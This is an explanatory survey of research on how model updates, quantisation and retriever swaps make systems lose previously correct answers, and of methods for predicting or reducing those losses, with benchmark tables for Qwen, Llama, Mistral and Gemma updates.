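Retraining a large language model to rank its answers would take far too much compute. Sheng and Lu instead looked for warning signs in the outputs and internal calculations of the old and new models. They studied five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They also included the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a boundary case, in which the new model is much stronger. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and openly available weights. Most of the warning signs can't be measured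 without access to the weights. None of the models used a reasoning mode, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

The simplest signal is the new model's confidence, measured as the probability of its chosen option for a multiple-choice question, or the average log-probability of its tokens for a longer answer. Sheng and Lu compared this with signals that need both models. One, likelihood drift, measures how much more probable the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one. Another compares the two models' probabilities for every likely next token, and a third measures how much the models' internal representations of the same text differ.

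They scored each signal by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that did not flip. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A signal can score well simply by repeating what confidence already shows, so they used an added-value test:

1. Fit a formula that predicts negative flips from the new model's confidence alone.
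2. Fit a second formula that also uses the other signal.
3. Compare their AUROCs on questions left out of the fitting.

The table shows the range over the five main updates, using only questions that the old model answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Correct answers lost | AUROC of confidence | Change from adding likelihood drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 25% to 29% | 0.82 to 0.85 | Not applicable |
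| GPQA (hard multiple choice) | 29% to 47% | 0.65 to 0.74 | Not applicable |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3% to 24% | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.065 to +0.037 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 5% to 55% | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.007 to +0.079 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 10% to 25% | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.112 to +0.215 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 10% to 14% | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.023 to +0.103 |

The largest loss was on MATH, where the new Mistral model failed 248 of the 449 problems the old model had answered correctly, even though its overall accuracy was 1.8 percentage points higher.

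Confidence was usually enough to predict changed answers on multiple-choice questions and school mathematics. Signals that compare the two versions helped more often on hard mathematics and programming, but no signal was best for every update. For example, when Qwen2.5 replaced Qwen2, likelihood drift added nothing on MATH, while the change in internal representations raised the AUROC by 0.135. Combining signals rarely worked better than using the best one alone. The HumanEval results are especially uncertain because each update had only 10 to 17 negative flips.

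Sheng and Lu suggest that the best signal depends on the form of the answer. A multiple-choice answer is a single choice, so its probability captures most of the uncertainty, but a program can fail because of one wrong line even when the model gave nearly every token a high probability. They did not test this hypothesis directly.

Negative flips are also not limited to questions on which the old model had low confidence. Low confidence predicted them fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.84, but the AUROCs on HumanEval were only 0.44 to 0.64. The update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 was an exception on MMLU-Pro, with an AUROC of 0.30, which means that Llama 2 tended to be more confident in the correct answers that the update lost than in those it kept.

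### When the correct answers are unknown

These tests assume that the operator already knows which of the old model's answers were right. Prediction is then unnecessary for multiple-choice questions, because any change from a right answer must be wrong. The divergence between the two models' option probabilities had an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00 on MMLU-Pro, but Sheng and Lu treat it separately from the other signals because it is so closely tied to whether the answer changed.

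After deployment, the operator usually doesn't know the correct answers. When Sheng and Lu included all the MMLU-Pro questions, the AUROC of confidence fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63. Low confidence suggests that the new model is wrong, but often the old model was wrong too. In the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, only about 22% of the new model's errors were negative flips, so even a score that identified every error would have an AUROC of only about 0.75 for detecting these flips.

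Signals that compare the two models sometimes remained more predictive. On MMLU-Pro, the divergence between their option probabilities still scored 0.67 to 0.77. For programs, the score for likelihood drift fell only from 0.80 to 0.76 in one update, but from 0.64 to 0.52, close to random, in another.

### Sending risky requests back to the old model

Sheng and Lu then simulated a selective fallback, in which the old model answers the 10% of requests with the highest estimated risk and the new model answers the rest. Their paper gives detailed results for three cases. The last column shows the change expected if the 10% were chosen at random, calculated from each update's accuracy gain.

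| Update and benchmark | Negative flips | Repaired, cross-version signal | Repaired, confidence | Change in accuracy, cross-version signal | Change in accuracy, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 45 | 12 | 18 | −0.3 points | −0.9 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 26 | 8 | 4 | 0.0 points | −0.2 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 17 | 5 | 0 | +1.8 points | −1.8 points |

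The signals predicted changed answers better than chance, but the repairs often lost as many correct answers as they restored. A more accurate new model has more positive flips than negative ones, and sending a request back to the old model undoes either kind. In the Llama case, the fallback restored eight correct answers and lost about eight others.

Only the Gemma update gave a clear net gain, and that gain was three of the 164 problems. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so an operator who had to choose in advance might do worse.

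How often the old model has to run depends on the signal. If the signal is confidence, the old model has to run on only 10% of requests. The signal that worked for Gemma compares the two models on the old model's answer, so the old model has to answer every request before the operator can choose which answer to use.

### Running both models on every request

An operator who runs both models anyway can combine their predictions on every input. Adam and colleagues proposed such a method, Accumulated Model Combination, in 2023 as an alternative to distillation. It trains the new model without constraints, then uses a rule to combine the two models' predictions into a final one.

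The simplest rule is to use the more confident model's prediction. A stricter rule also compares the probability each model gave its final prediction during training, averaged over all epochs. The operator uses the new model's prediction only if the new model leads on both scores. Suppose the new model's confidence is 0.80 and the old model's is 0.70, but their training averages are 0.55 and 0.65. The operator would use the new model's prediction under the simple rule but keep the old model's under the stricter one.

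Choosing between the two models' predictions can't add negative flips to those the new model already has, because if the old model is right and the final answer is wrong, that answer must have come from the new model. Adam and colleagues also proved that choosing the more confident model doesn't lower accuracy, provided that the confidences of both models and of the combination are perfectly calibrated. Real models are often overconfident, but correcting this made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where the negative flip rate was 2.17% without the correction and 2.19% with it. Both models were overconfident in similar ways, so the correction rarely changed which one was more confident.

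A third method trains a small network to make a new prediction from both models' outputs. Its training targets mix the true labels with the old model's predictions, as in distillation. The table gives negative flips as a share of all inputs. A dash means the method was less accurate than plain retraining. FairFace is a collection of face photographs.

| Data | Plain retraining | Distillation | Ensembles of up to seven | More confident model | Both scores | Small network |
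|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 4.4% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9% | 5.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 3.4% | – |
| FairFace | 12.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 6.4% | 4.0% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Income | 2.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 6.4% | 5.0% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.0% |

Requiring the new model to lead on both scores gave fewer negative flips than distillation or ensembles on all six datasets. The small network often had even fewer. When Adam and colleagues trained it only on the true labels, it was more accurate but had more negative flips, with 2.2% on SVHN. Larger ensembles still had more negative flips, with 5.0% on FairFace for an ensemble of 17.

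The comparison does not count accuracy gains over plain retraining, which puts ensembles at a disadvantage. The stricter rule also prevents about as many positive flips as negative ones, so it makes predictions more stable but loses some of the new model's corrections.

Keeping both models roughly doubles the compute needed for each prediction, while distillation adds none and an ensemble of seven needs seven times as much. Unlike an ensemble, this approach works with an old model already in service. The experiments cover only one update, though. At the next one, the operator would drop the oldest model to keep compute from growing, and could lose correct answers that only the dropped model gave.

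Other methods also keep the old model running alongside the new one. Gated fusion, which Lai, Mansimov and colleagues proposed for language tasks in 2023, blends the two models' predictions for each input instead of choosing between them. For structured outputs such as parse trees, Adam and colleagues describe an earlier method in which the new model generates several candidates and the old model picks one.

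### Does disagreement between two precisions reveal errors?

People who run a small language model on their own computer often have it at more than one precision. Since quantisation mostly flips uncertain answers, a lower-precision copy might help check the model's answers with little extra compute. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested this on two Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. An 8-bit copy answered 8,398 multiple-choice questions, and a lower-precision copy processed the same prompts. The error score was 1 minus the probability that the lower-precision copy assigned to the 8-bit copy's answer.

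They compared this score with the entropy of the 8-bit answer and with a second 8-bit pass with the options in a different order. Here AUROC, computed on half of the questions, measures how well each score detects wrong answers. The best lower-precision copy was the 6-bit one. The amount of weight data the computer has to read is given as a multiple of one 8-bit pass.

| Score | Extra cost | AUROC, 0.6B model | AUROC, 1.7B model |
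|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0 | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| 6-bit copy | 0.76 | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Options reordered | 1.00 | 0.732 | 0.809 |

The 6-bit copy predicted changed answers no better than entropy, which can be computed from the first copy's probabilities without running a second copy. The two scores ranked the smaller model's answers in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, so the second copy added little new information. Reordering the options added more.

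Copies with coarser rounding gave a worse signal. The 3-bit copy of the smaller model changed 74% of its answers and was close to guessing. It disagreed most with the 8-bit copy's confident answers, which are more often right, so greater divergence between the copies became a weak sign that the answer was correct. Random noise about as large as the 4-bit rounding errors gave a similar signal to the rounding, so Khan and T found no evidence that quantisation is a special source of information.

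They also used the scores to decide which questions to pass from the smaller model to the larger one. Passing 20% of questions to the larger model raised accuracy from 49.5% to 53.9% with entropy, 54.7% with the 6-bit copy and 56.7% with reordered options. But with the same total computation as the reordering method, an operator using entropy could pass 51% of questions to the larger model and reach 61.3%. When a larger model is available, it is better to use the extra computation to send it more questions. These results come from simulated rounding and multiple-choice questions, and larger models might behave differently.

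### Replacing only the retriever

Answers can also change when the language model stays the same. In many question-answering systems, a language model, called the reader, writes its answer from passages that a retriever finds. *RAGFlip* measured what happens when a neural retriever replaces BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question.

The study compared three neural retrievers with BM25 on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and the finance collection FiQA. It counted a negative flip when BM25 found at least one relevant passage for a question and the new retriever found none. When the system retrieved only one passage, negative flips occurred on 8.6% to 37.5% of the questions where BM25 had succeeded. With ten passages, the range was 1.9% to 12.4%. Every new retriever still did better than BM25 overall. On Natural Questions with ten passages, for instance,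 the retriever E5 failed on 63 of the 1,600 questions where BM25 had succeeded, but succeeded on 1,422 where BM25 had failed.

Counting a search as successful if it finds any relevant passage can hide losses on questions that need several. HotpotQA questions usually require facts from more than one passage. When success required finding every relevant passage in the top ten, the share of BM25's successes lost on HotpotQA rose from about 2% to between 12.3% and 17.3%.

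An operator can reduce the losses by mixing the two rankings, without retrieving more passages. One method takes passages from each list in turn. Another, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each passage a score of 1/(60 + rank) in each list and adds the two scores. A passage ranked fifth in both lists therefore scores higher (2/65, or 0.031) than one ranked first in one list and missing from the other (1/61, or 0.016). The table shows the effect for the retriever BGE with ten passages, where the net gain is questions gained minus questions lost.

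| Collection | Lost, BGE alone | Lost, alternating | Lost, rank fusion | Net gain, BGE alone | Net gain, alternating | Net gain, rank fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 97 | 48 | 23 | 1,177 | 1,024 | 873 |
| HotpotQA | 143 | 40 | 24 | 604 | 669 | 677 |
| FiQA | 28 | 17 | 6 | 156 | 143 | 137 |

Mixing always reduced losses, but on Natural Questions and FiQA it also removed some of the new retriever's advantage. Rank fusion favours passages on both lists, so it can drop a relevant passage that only the new retriever found. Keeping all ten passages from each retriever avoids every loss by this measure, but the reader may have to process up to 20 passages.

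*RAGFlip* gave the HotpotQA passages to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to test whether losing a passage changed its answers. The model went from a right answer to a wrong one on 15% to 21% of questions with a retrieval flip, compared with 1% to 7% of questions for which both retrievers had succeeded. The share wasn't higher mainly because the model had already answered about 80% of the flipped questions wrongly with BM25's passages. Of the 79 it had answered correctly, it got 76 wrong after the change. A better model could therefore lose more right answers from the same retrieval flips, unless it knows the answers without the passages.
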